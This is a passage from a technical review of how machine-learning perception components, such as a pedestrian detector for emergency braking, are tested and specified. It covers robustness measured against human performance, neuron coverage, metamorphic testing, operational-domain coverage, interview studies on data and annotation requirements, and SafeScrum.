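2. Measure the change as people perceive it. The settings of an image program are a poor guide, because brightening can make a dark picture clearer and a bright one harder to read. Hu and colleagues use a measure of image quality, visual information fidelity (VIF), and define the visual change as Δ = 1 − VIF. They set Δ to 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture. At 1, all the visual information has gone.
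3. Show people original and blurred pictures for a fifth of a second each, and ask whether each contains a pedestrian. Nobody sees two versions of the same picture.
4. Sort the answers by Δ and find two limits. Up to the limit t_c, people are as accurate as on the originals. Up to t_p, they keep giving the answer that people gave for the original.
5. Blur the test images by random amounts within these limits and run the detector. It must be at least as accurate on the blurred images as on the originals. It must also keep its answers as often as it does when the change is barely visible.

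Hu and colleagues carried this out for pictures of cars. About 2,000 participants gave 40,000 answers on pictures altered in eight ways. For frost, the limits were 0.84 for t_c and 0.91 for t_p, so people tolerate frost that removes most of the measured information. These limits hold only for similar pictures. For much smaller pictures, both frost limits were 0.61, so the makers of a pedestrian detector would need a new experiment with pictures from their own camera.

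None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. That result sounds worse than it is. If m₀ is the accuracy on the originals, m the accuracy on the altered images and σ the standard error of the difference, a network passes when

(m₀ − m) + 1.645σ ≤ 0

For one network under added noise, m₀ − m was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061, so the left side came to 0.0145 and the network failed. To pass with that standard error, it would have had to be a full percentage point more accurate on the noisy pictures than on the originals, which was impossible because it already got 99.5% of the originals right. A larger sample reduces σ, but a network that is equally accurate on both sets still passes only one time in twenty.

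Engineers can fix the rule by allowing a small loss of accuracy. Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 93.0% of 10,000 original images and 92.8% of 10,000 blurred ones. The standard error of the difference is about 0.36 points, so with 95% confidence the loss is at most 0.8 points. The detector fails the original rule but passes one that allows a loss of one point. Someone then has to justify the one-point limit, and the results of the experiment with people are not enough to do so.

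The requirement is also relative, so a detector that misses wheelchair users in sharp pictures may miss them in blurred ones too and still pass. In addition, Δ describes the picture as a whole. An adult 40 metres from SMIRK's camera might be 45 pixels tall and 15 wide in the image, about 0.2% of the frame, so a smear of dirt that hides the person completely would hardly change the score.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of image change, 16 categories of object and 21 networks. No network matched people's accuracy over the whole range from an untouched picture to an unrecognisable one, and the gap was largest for blur. Some networks beat people on very noisy pictures. The older benchmark, ImageNet-C, had partly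 hidden the gap because it uses only five preset strengths of each kind of change. For the nine kinds that Shen and colleagues checked, its images covered 33% to 59% of the range of visual change.

Training closes part of the gap. Shen and colleagues score a network by the share of human accuracy it matches over the whole range. After further training on about 12,000 altered pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 improved from 52% to 69% for frost and from 57% to 77% for a glass-like blur. They also found that different kinds of random noise affect people in much the same way but can affect networks differently. A tester who uses only one kind because they all look alike may therefore miss a weakness.

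The severity of weather effects is harder to grade than that of noise. *AegisBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for detectors used to find people from the air in search and rescue, ties the severity of each effect to a measurable property of the image. The average of that property over 20 sample images must either rise or fall steadily across three levels of severity. Eight of the nine effects pass this check. Rain streaks have no usable measure, because the streaks add edges to the image while the accompanying blur removes edges.

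Distance may be a more useful measure than visual change for a brake designer. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) gathers figures for how far away people notice objects on a railway track, which range from 147 to 600 metres for an adult-sized target and from 106 to 320 metres for a child-sized one. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) offers a matching measure for detectors, the distance up to which their output stays reliable under a chosen rule. This distance tends to shrink as visibility gets worse. Engineers can compare it directly with a car's stopping distance, such as the 29 metres in which an emergency brake can stop a car from 70 km/h on a dry road.

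### Coverage of code and of neurons

Testers of conventional software use coverage criteria to judge whether they have tested enough. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports that safety standards call for tests that execute every statement or every branch of the code, or that achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), depending on the integrity level. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The emergency brake controller brakes only when the radar gives less than four seconds to collision and the detector reports a pedestrian. Three tests are enough to achieve MC/DC for this decision. The car brakes in the first, where both conditions are true, and does not brake in the other two, where a different condition is false each time.

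A network has hardly any branches to cover, so researchers turned to its neurons, the small units that each combine several numbers into one output. Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). For a set of tests T and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (all neurons)

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. A few images can cover nearly every neuron if t is close to zero, but some neurons may stay uncovered at a high t however many images the testers add.

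Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). A neuron in one layer serves as the condition, and a neuron in the next layer serves as the decision. Under one of their four criteria, two test images cover such a pair if both neurons switch on or off between the images and no other neuron in the condition's layer does. Two adjacent layers with 1,000 neurons each contain a million pairs. Many neurons usually switch between two ordinary photographs, so testers need a program to construct suitable images.

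Higher coverage is useful only if it helps testers find more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues took existing programs that search for images a network gets wrong and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. Higher coverage came with fewer wrong answers, less natural images and a narrower range of predicted categories. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues had suspected that earlier successes owed more to the search for deceptive images than to coverage. With natural images, they found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of mistakes it exposed. Dong, Zhang and colleagues compared 100 networks and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness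 for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

An earlier study of conventional code had found a similar result. For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes assembled 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and planted small faults in the code. Suites with higher coverage found more of the faults, but much of this advantage came from having more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation between coverage and faults found was low to moderate. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argued that researchers should not hold the number of tests constant in this way, so the strength of the relationship in conventional code remains open to dispute.

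Code coverage is useful even to a sceptic, because a programmer can read a line that no test has executed and write a test for it. A tester can't do the same for an inactive neuron, since few people could say what it responds to or whether it matters. According to Jöckel and colleagues, a programmer can trace a failed test to a fault in the code and correct it, but a trained model has nothing equivalent to a fault, so its developers have to build a new model and collect new test data.

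### Testing without an oracle

Labelling images takes time, and an unlabelled image has no recorded right answer. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for one by checking whether a program's answers to related inputs are consistent. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for x and for π − x, and a tester can check this without knowing either sine.

For the pedestrian detector, a suitable relation uses mirror images. If the detector draws a box around a pedestrian, it should draw the mirrored box when someone flips the picture from left to right. In an image 752 pixels wide, a box with its left edge at x and a width of w should reappear with its left edge at

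x′ = 752 − x − w

A box 20 pixels wide that starts at pixel 300 should therefore start at pixel 432 in the flipped image. If the detector finds nothing there, at least one of its two outputs is wrong. Flipping keeps everyone in the image, whereas shifting it sideways can move people out of the frame.

The relation cannot expose a mistake that the detector makes in both the original image and the flipped one. Flipping does not change the low contrast between a dark coat and a dark hedge, for example, so the detector may miss the pedestrian in both. Suppose it misses 7% of pedestrians in the original images and 7% in the flipped ones, including 5% that it misses in both. The test then reveals a conflict for 4% of pedestrians, 2% missed only in the originals and 2% only in the flipped images, but does not reveal the 5% missed in both.

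Hu and colleagues require a network to keep its answer when an image changes within limits set by measurements on people. This requirement is also a metamorphic relation. Testing networks against it revealed differences that their accuracy did not show. Under image compression, one of seven networks ranked second in accuracy on an existing benchmark but last at keeping its own answers.

Metamorphic tests can check the training program as well as the trained network. If programmers swap the red and blue channels in all the training and test images, the retrained network should perform about as well as the original, because the task does not depend on channel order. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers Using Metamorphic Testing*, used relations like this between the original and changed runs to catch 71% of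 the bugs in two learning programs. Those bugs were ordinary programming errors, and the method would not reveal, for example, that the training data contain no children.

Test generators produce new images designed to make a network fail. A failure on such an image matters only if the image could occur and still matches its label. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2023), Riccio and Tonella compared five generators on three image classification tasks, using two automatic validity checks and 220 human assessors. The automatic checks accepted 84% of the generated images, but they agreed with the assessors on only 78% and did worse on highly detailed images, which are the kind a road camera produces. Some of the valid images no longer matched their labels, as when a generator distorts a handwritten 4 into a valid 9.

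The 84% figure covers all the generated images. It could be lower among the images that make a network fail, because a network can easily make a mistake on an unrecognisable picture. Suppose a generator finds 1,000 images in which a detector misses the pedestrian, and 300 of them no longer show a pedestrian. An engineer who retrains the detector on all 1,000 teaches it to report pedestrians who are not there, so the car will brake more often when nothing is in its way.

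### The network alone and in the driving loop

All of these tests examine the network by itself, on a fixed set of images. In a car, the network's output affects where the car goes, and so changes the next image. Haq, Shin and colleagues compared the two situations in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), using networks that steer a car directly from camera images. In the offline tests, they compared the network's steering angle for each recorded image with the correct one. In the online tests, the network drove a simulated car, and they checked for unsafe departures from the centre of the lane.

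The offline tests missed many safety violations that the simulated drives revealed, although large offline errors always led to severe violations in simulation. Small errors can add up when a network drives. A car travelling at 70 km/h with its heading off by one degree drifts about a metre sideways in three seconds, and by then the camera shows a view that a careful driver's recordings may not contain.

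In a follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), the team looked for situations in which offline tests were as accurate as online ones, so that testers could skip some of the resource-intensive simulation. They found no way to identify such situations, so testers cannot tell when to skip it. Offline tests can still reject bad networks early, since the large errors were always serious.

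An emergency brake may behave differently because its detector does not steer. At 70 km/h on a dry road, the detector has about 25 images in which to find the pedestrian. A miss in one image may do no harm, so the offline miss rate can overstate the danger, but it understates the danger if the pedestrian is hard to see in all 25. Testing the whole braking system in a simulator distinguishes these cases.

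Of the experiments on test methods, Haq and colleagues' comes closest to measuring harm, but the harm is simulated. They found that simulated images produced prediction errors similar to those from real images. This supports using simulated images to test these networks, but it doesn't show that the simulated traffic, tyres or pedestrians behave like real ones.

### Choosing test data by defect type

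Testers can choose their data by the defects they expect to find if neuron coverage is a poor guide. Sahu and Carlan borrow this approach from conventional software, where testers list recurring types of defect, such as division by zero, and write tests that would expose each one. For a learned component, the types might include poor performance in snow, sensitivity to noise or a gap in the operational domain. The tester measures how well the data cover each type, adds images and keeps those that lower the component's score.

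In one experiment, a stop-sign recogniser missed 3.33% of the signs in the original test set and 32.6% after synthetic snow was added. With a runtime monitor that rejected unfamiliar images, the miss rate fell to 7.9% among the snowy images it accepted. Such a monitor makes the recogniser safer only if the car has something else to rely on when the monitor rejects an image.

Sahu and Carlan generated images to produce combinations of active neurons that the test data lacked, and the miss rate reached 98.33%. A rate that high calls for the kind of human check that Riccio and Tonella made, because a rule that keeps any image that lowers the score does not separate hard images from those in which even people can no longer see the stop sign, which a recogniser ought to miss.

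Their other component, which finds railway track in camera images, shows how coverage of conditions can mislead. The testers labelled each image with the things and conditions in it, and 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.71%) occurred together somewhere in the data. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. Adding synthetic fog lowered the score for overlap between the predicted and the actual track from 58% to 44%.

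Pair coverage is popular because the number of full combinations grows so quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with five values each give nearly ten million combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen images can cover every pair. Those images would still leave out most combinations of three values, perhaps including a child at dusk in rain.

### Covering the operational domain

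European guidance requires test data for aircraft to cover the whole operational domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) works out what this would mean for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter, including the difference in altitude and the seconds left until the aircraft are closest. Dividing each variable's range into small intervals gives 55,296,000 combinations.

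The team reduced this number in two stages. They fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advisory, which left 192,000 combinations. They then removed encounters that could not become a conflict. An aircraft can change altitude by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. With a near miss defined as 100 feet of vertical separation, two aircraft are out of danger if the difference in altitude exceeds

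h = 100 + 53τ feet

where τ is the number of seconds left. With ten seconds to go, the limit is about 630 feet. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, and 76,416 combinations remained.

The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so the low figure is not a fault in them, but it shows that the size of a data set is a poor measure of its variety. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

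The reductions need as much scrutiny as the percentage. Stefani and colleagues describe them as conservative, which is true of the altitude limit as long as the other aircraft flies level. If it may climb or descend, the number of combinations rises again and the limit has to allow for both aircraft. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is more doubtful, because a faulty advisory could turn them back towards each other, and a test should find such a mistake. The team also stresses that "covered" means only that somebody has tried the combination. One correct advisory is very little evidence about the failure rate within that combination, for the same reason that a short run of failure-free tests supports only a weak claim.

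A camera adds a difficulty that VerticalCAS does not have, because the operational domain describes the world but the network receives pixels. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) restates some of the domain's conditions as properties of the image, such as that objects must cover between 20 and 400 square pixels and that average brightness must lie within a set range. A program can check both conditions on every image, but it cannot check in this way whether the object is a child.

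Engineers may also leave a condition out of the domain altogether, as happened with fog on the railway. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose drawing the boundary from recorded data instead of an expert's list. Each recorded situation gives nearby situations a score between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. For a new situation x, the method combines the scores αᵢ(x) into

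α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − αₙ(x))

and counts x as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. Two recorded situations that each contribute 0.4 give 0.64. The boundary can then follow relationships that an expert would struggle to write down, such as how landing speed varies with the weather. It depends on the variables in the recording, however. If nobody recorded visibility, a foggy run at an ordinary speed looks like any other run.

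After listing the conditions, engineers must still show that the component meets its target in each of them. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this for networks that find cars in lidar data. The system discards any detection on which its four networks disagree too much. The target is that, on average, at most 1% of the remaining detections in a frame are wrong. They set the permitted disagreement in one condition, such as clear weather, and checked whether the target still held in another, such as rain.

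How often they reached a verdict depended on what they counted as an independent test. When they counted every frame, they reached one in 168 of 240 comparisons. But frames from the same drive show the same cars and weather, and when they counted each recording only once, they reached a verdict in just five comparisons, all at a 10% limit included for exploration. To confirm the 1% target in a new condition, they would need at least 368 recordings without a wrong detection. The larger of the two public data sets had 67 recordings available for testing, about ten of them with rain.

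The frame counts are still useful as a warning. With the limit set at 10%, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. A standard score for how well the disagreement separates right detections from wrong ones did not fall, so an engineer who checked only that score would have missed the increase. Where the settings met the 1% target in a new condition, they kept at most 29% of the networks' correct car detections.

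The recordings in that data set last about 20 seconds each, so 368 of them amount to only two hours of driving. They are hard to collect because they have to come from separate occasions, in every condition for which the engineers want to make the claim.

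## Interviews and surveys on communication between engineers

Test data can cover only the conditions that somebody asks for. In the car industry, the person who knows that a condition matters often works for a different company from whoever collects or labels the images. A carmaker writes the safety requirements, a supplier trains the detector, and an annotation company draws the boxes around pedestrians. Researchers have interviewed people at each of these stages about what information is lost between them.

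Interviews are good evidence of where engineers think the problems are, but weaker evidence of how often those problems occur, because researchers choose participants for their experience and not at random. Most of the interviews about perception systems in cars come from one group at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, which drew heavily on the Swedish car industry. Agreement among its studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among studies by independent teams.

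### Training data and runtime monitors

*An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with ten people who had worked on machine learning for critical systems. Eight came from five companies, including a carmaker, a camera maker and a telecommunications firm, and two were academics who had worked in industry. The researchers picked out 117 statements about specifying training data and 77 about specifying runtime monitors, the separate programs that watch a component in use. They discussed a first list of themes with a focus group of 13 people and settled on 17 challenges.

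A function developer gave an example of a requirement whose meaning was lost in communication: "we shall collect data under varying weather conditions. What does that mean?" Another interviewee wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Six of the ten interviewees said that requirements for the variety or completeness of the data were missing. Without these requirements, teams choose data according to unwritten habits.

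Someone who asks for driving data from "varying weather" may have a hazard in mind, such as spray that hides a pedestrian. The people collecting the data receive only that phrase, and they could meet the request with either a few drives in drizzle or a winter of driving in fog and snow.

The same vagueness makes monitors hard to specify. To build a monitor that raises an alarm when a camera's images get too dark, for example, engineers need a data requirement that sets a minimum brightness. Five interviewees had trouble choosing metrics or limits for monitors. One could not examine a network's inner workings because the supplier did not want to reveal them.

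Five interviewees also complained that safety standards gave them little guidance on learned components. That complaint may be partly out of date, because the interviews took place before ISO published its specification on AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800.

### From a safety goal to a pixel

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews that covered how engineers break a safety requirement down into smaller ones. The 19 interviewees came from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company, and took part in seven sessions, most of them with groups. One interviewee said that engineers usually start from a goal, such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, sketch an architecture, and divide the goal among its parts until each part has its own requirement.

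Interviewees found that this works for the conventional parts of a car but is much harder for data and labels. One interviewee could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw their boxes, because that depends on how the software uses the boxes. The developers have to translate the first requirement into the second, and after several such steps "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere".

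How precise the annotator must be depends on the software. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres is 42.5 pixels tall in the image. If the box is two pixels too short and the software estimates distance from the height of the box, it places the person at 42 metres, and a car travelling at 70 km/h brakes a tenth of a second late. If a radar measures the distance, as in SMIRK, the error hardly matters. An annotation company that knows only the collision target cannot tell which case applies.

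Information also gets lost on its way back to the people who write the requirements. One interviewee had received precise, well-written requirements from clients but found that nobody could meet them with the clients' data. The interviewee also asked how to tell whether a data set contains "enough variety of children", and had no measure for this.

### Requirements that labellers decide

When the requirements leave a question open, the person labelling the image has to answer it. An interviewee told Habibullah and colleagues about a project in which annotators had to mark whether each vehicle was in the car's own lane, but could not tell which lane that was while the car was changing lanes.

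For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes between October 2024 and April 2025. One interviewee, a university researcher, described guidelines that did not strictly define a "relevant" pedestrian, and confusion over whether a person on a scooter counted as one. The researcher also said that carmakers' requirements could be incomplete or altered by the time they reached the annotators. People at the companies described similar losses of information. A machine learning expert at a carmaker said that teams labelling their own data often pass on details in meetings, and that people soon forget them.

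The labellers' decision determines what the detector is required to do. If they leave scooter riders unmarked, training teaches the network to treat riders as background. If they label the test images the same way, the test will not count missed riders as errors. If only half the labellers mark riders, the detector will disagree with the labels for half the riders, whether it detects riders or ignores them.

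Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, analysed the same 19 people's comments on data and annotation, and then held a workshop with 25 people from industry. When the participants voted on the most important annotation problems, consistency came first with five of the 31 votes. Several other problems got four, and pixel precision got none. One interviewee explained that hundreds of annotators had read a specification differently, so the same type of object was labelled differently from one image to the next.

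Even the same person may label the same data differently on different occasions. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, 81% of their second labels matched their first.

Such percentages can hide serious disagreement about rare cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

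κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two labellers each mark 10% of pedestrians as relevant. If they chose those pedestrians at random, they would agree on 82% of labels. If they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, and each labeller has left out half the pedestrians the other marked.

Longer instructions do not necessarily help. An expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators should not have to read 140 pages of guidelines. Several interviewees wanted annotators to know what the labels are for. A testing expert at a carmaker, for example, warned that underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance. An annotator who knows this has a reason to include an edge they are unsure about.

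Saeeda and colleagues identified 18 types of annotation error, including missing edge cases and ambiguous instructions. They started with 64 problems and dropped every one that interviewees had mentioned three times or fewer. The shorter list is easier to use as a checklist, but it doesn't show how dangerous the dropped problems are.

### Data scientists and software engineers

Requirements also get lost between teams in the same company. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 45 people from 28 organisations, from startups to large technology companies. About half worked mainly on machine learning, and the rest included software engineers and managers. The researchers compared the interviews with 61 papers and sent a draft to the participants. The ten who replied all generally agreed with it. The study was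 not limited to safety-critical software.

Nahar and colleagues found that most problems arose in setting requirements, obtaining training data, and building the model into the product. In 13 of the organisations, data scientists built a model first and others designed a product around it. The data scientists often received some data and a request for high accuracy, with little explanation of how anyone would use the model.

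Another 13 organisations started with the product, but its requirements often did not reach the people building the model. One team could not decide which data were in scope because it did not know the model's target domain. A team training a pedestrian detector would have the same problem if nobody had told it whether the car would drive in towns.

In another case, the product team and the model team had made different assumptions about the model's inputs, which they discovered late in the project after much discussion. Differences in vocabulary make such misunderstandings more likely. Data scientists may use "performance" to mean accuracy, while many software engineers take it to mean response time.

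Model teams rarely received requirements for anything beyond accuracy and data security, and usually did not feel responsible for testing how fast their models ran. For an emergency brake, that speed is a safety requirement, because a car at 70 km/h travels almost two metres in each extra tenth of a second the detector takes.

Several model teams also considered their work finished once they had delivered an accurate model, and several product teams tested the whole system only ad hoc. Nobody was then clearly responsible for whole-system testing, which in Haq and colleagues' driving simulations revealed violations that tests of the network alone had missed.

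Data scientists who could hire their own data collectors or labellers were more satisfied than those who had to accept whatever data another team supplied, but they still had trouble making themselves understood. One gave the same specification to several labelling companies and got widely different labels because the specification was unclear.

### How common the problems are

Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024) put similar questions to a larger group in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*. They analysed 188 complete responses from 25 countries, collected between January and April 2022.

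| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Managing customers' expectations is among the hardest tasks | 67% |
| Aligning requirements with data is among the hardest tasks | 57% |
| Data scientists handle the requirements | 55% |
| Managing changing requirements is among the hardest tasks | 36% |
| Nobody documents the requirements | 17% |
| Requirements engineers handle the requirements | 11% |

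Kalinowski and colleagues published confidence intervals that are much too narrow. For undocumented requirements, their interval runs from 16.8% to 17.1%, while the usual formula for 188 answers gives about 12% to 22%. They drew 1,000 random resamples from the survey answers, and an interval this narrow reflects the uncertainty in the average of those resamples rather than how far a sample of this size may be from the true share.

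Even that range assumes a random sample, but the researchers sent the survey to partner companies and shared it on social media, and many respondents worked in fields such as banking and sales. The survey is good evidence that missing requirements are common in machine learning projects, but it does not show how common they are among makers of brakes or aircraft, whose standards require documentation.

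Existing documents can become outdated as the system changes. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people, mostly from car companies and their suppliers, between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" to mean requirements that teams leave incomplete, ambiguous or outdated. For example, a perception system that once only detected objects may now predict where they will go, while its documents still do not state how far ahead it must predict or how certain it must be. One interviewee said that authorities and testers now adapt safety tests to individual countries, so a developer may have to maintain several versions of a requirement.

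Many of the printed quotations describe changes in technology, and Saeeda and Abraham infer from them that documents and tests have lagged behind. The inference is plausible, but they did not compare a company's written requirements with what its detector does, which would show how large the debt is.

### What is peculiar to learned components

Many of these problems would be familiar in any software project. Habibullah and colleagues describe changing specifications and poor traceability as long-recognised problems, although learned components make both worse. Nahar and colleagues make a similar point about unstable software libraries. Vague requests from customers, separate vocabularies and missing documentation are also old problems. None of these researchers interviewed comparable teams that build only conventional software, so they have to rely on older studies for the comparison.

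Some of the difficulties do seem to come from machine learning itself. Customers of any software can ask for too much, but a data scientist often cannot tell whether a target is achievable before training a model. One participant in Nahar and colleagues' study had a project manager who wanted to promise no false positives. Deriving data requirements from safety requirements is also new, and nobody has a general way to calculate them.

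Annotation differs most from ordinary software practice. Programmers and labellers may both settle an unanswered question in a specification without asking anyone, but a programmer's decision leaves a line of code that a reviewer can read and challenge. A labeller's decision about how to label scooter riders, for example, is spread over thousands of images and then over the parameters of a network, so a reviewer can find it only by knowing to look for scooters.

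### Remedies and their evaluation

The proposed remedies mostly involve writing down what one group knows and another needs. One traces each data requirement back to a hazard. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe SACE, a method for autonomous systems. Engineers using it define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, derive system safety requirements and divide them among the components. For a learned component, they then use AMLAS, the framework that SMIRK's developers followed. Neither method explains in detail how to turn a component's safety requirement into requirements for its model and data.

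Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest filling that gap with satisfaction arguments, which explain why meeting the lower requirements is enough to meet the higher one. Suppose annotators skip any figure less than 25 pixels tall to save time. At 70 km/h on a dry road, SMIRK has to detect a pedestrian as the distance closes from 78 to 29 metres. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.1 metres tall appears less than 25 pixels tall beyond 44 metres. The training data would therefore contain no labels for such children between 44 and 78 metres away, and the detector may learn to ignore them at that range. It would then have about eight images in which to detect the child instead of 25.

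An engineer who had to write the argument linking the hazard to the data would have reason to check the 25-pixel rule, unlike an annotation company that had never seen the hazard analysis. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report that industry has not yet widely adopted tools for such specifications.

Written annotation rules make labellers' decisions visible, especially if labellers can report cases that the rules don't cover and the rules are then revised. The best evidence concerns a structured labelling tool that Kulesza and colleagues designed for people whose idea of a category shifts as they work. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report that the tool made labels more consistent. Consistent labels can still be unsafe, for example if every labeller ignores scooter riders. There is less evidence for the catalogue of 18 annotation errors, which four practitioners reviewed and judged useful.

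Heyn and colleagues propose shared architectural views, which are linked descriptions of the same system covering its context, data, model, hardware and safety. If the hazard analysis identifies dusk as dangerous, a link to the data view requires someone to state how much of the data was recorded at dusk. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) similarly recommends that the owners of the system, each subsystem and each component approve its documentation and track changes. This work takes time, and one practitioner in that study had one software developer for every four machine learning scientists.

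Heyn and colleagues asked six people at a meeting of a related research project to rate their recommendations. Five agreed that engineers should relate specification problems to the architecture, and one was neutral. Four agreed that companies should avoid restrictive secrecy about their models, one was neutral and one disagreed. These ratings show that the recommendations seem sensible to people in the field. Building and testing a prototype was outside the scope of the study.

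A component contract states what a part needs and where it is known to fail. Nahar and colleagues recommend formal agreements on the quantity and quality of data. For describing models, they suggest starting with model cards, which are short documents about a model's intended use and measured performance. A contract for a pedestrian detector could state that nobody has tested the detector on people lying in the road. The team designing the brake could then restrict the detector's use or add another sensor.

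Carmakers' staff were wary of fixing too many requirements in advance. One told Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues that a company cannot send a blueprint to five suppliers and pick the cheapest, because both sides have to revise the requirements as they learn what the data and model can do. A contract can still fix requirements in advance if it also sets out how to change them.

The National Academies recommend a separate team for verification data. Such a team is likely to expose assumptions that the developers share without noticing, but only if it starts from the hazards. If it receives the developers' annotation guide, it will leave out the same distant children that the developers did. None of the interview studies compared projects with and without such a team.

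| Remedy | What it makes explicit | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements traced to hazards | Why the data must include a condition | Proposals and examples, little industrial use |
| Structured labelling tool | How labellers interpret a category | An experiment found more consistent labels |
| Catalogue of annotation errors | What can go wrong in labelling | Four practitioners judged it useful |
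| Shared architectural views | Which hazards, data and design choices depend on each other | Six people rated the idea |
| Data contracts and model cards | What a component needs and where it fails | Recommended from interviews, effect not measured |
| Separate team for test data | Assumptions that developers share | No comparison in these studies |

None of these evaluations measured whether a remedy reduces accidents. Accidents are too rare for a single company to detect a difference, but it could run a smaller trial. Two teams could each build a pedestrian detector with the same hazard analysis and budget, with only one team required to trace its data requirements to the hazards. A third team could then count the pedestrians each detector misses in hazardous scenes new to both.

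## Studies of agile practice in safety-critical development

Tracing every data requirement to a hazard only works for hazards that engineers already know about. Agile development assumes that people discover much of what they need by seeing something work. Developers keep a prioritised list of requirements, called the backlog. They build and test the top few items in a cycle of one to four weeks, show the customer the result, and change or reorder the requirements as needed before the next cycle. In Scrum, one of the two most common agile methods, each cycle is called a sprint, and the team meets briefly every day to report progress and problems.

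Safety engineers long doubted that they could use agile methods. Committees wrote the safety standards for plan-driven development, usually the V-model. Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen (2013) note in *Safety standards and Scrum* that such development copes badly with changing requirements. Under these standards, hazard analysis comes first, every requirement must be traced to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and the safety argument must be complete before release. A team that changes its requirements every three weeks would seem to need to repeat this work each time.

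### SafeScrum and tests written in advance

The same three researchers had already proposed a compromise in *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software* (2012). Their method, now written SafeScrum, keeps much of the safety work outside the sprints:

1. Before the first sprint, engineers describe the system's environment, analyse the hazards, set the integrity level and derive the safety requirements.
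2. They put the safety requirements in one backlog and the functional requirements, which change more often, in another. Cross-references show which functions affect which safety requirements.
3. In each sprint, developers take the top functional items and the safety items connected with them. They usually write an automated test before the code, and they update the trace links as they go.
4. At the end of the sprint, they check the new software against both backlogs, if possible with an independent safety validator. Engineers outside the sprint team decide whether new safety requirements are necessary.
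5. After the last sprint, a final safety validation covers the whole system. It should be shorter than usual because most of the software has already passed a check.

For the emergency brake, a louder warning to the driver would be a functional item. A cross-reference would link it to the safety requirement that the brakes act within half a second, because a warning that delayed the brakes would violate that requirement.

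Stålhane and colleagues compared Scrum with all 372 items in the software part of IEC 61508. They had doubts about 49, which they reduced to 15 by moving most of the planning outside the sprints. Seven of these concerned documentation and proof of compliance, and some assessors had told them they would accept whiteboard photographs as a record of a meeting. The researchers designed the adapted method themselves and judged it compatible with the standard before trying it in industry, although case studies followed.

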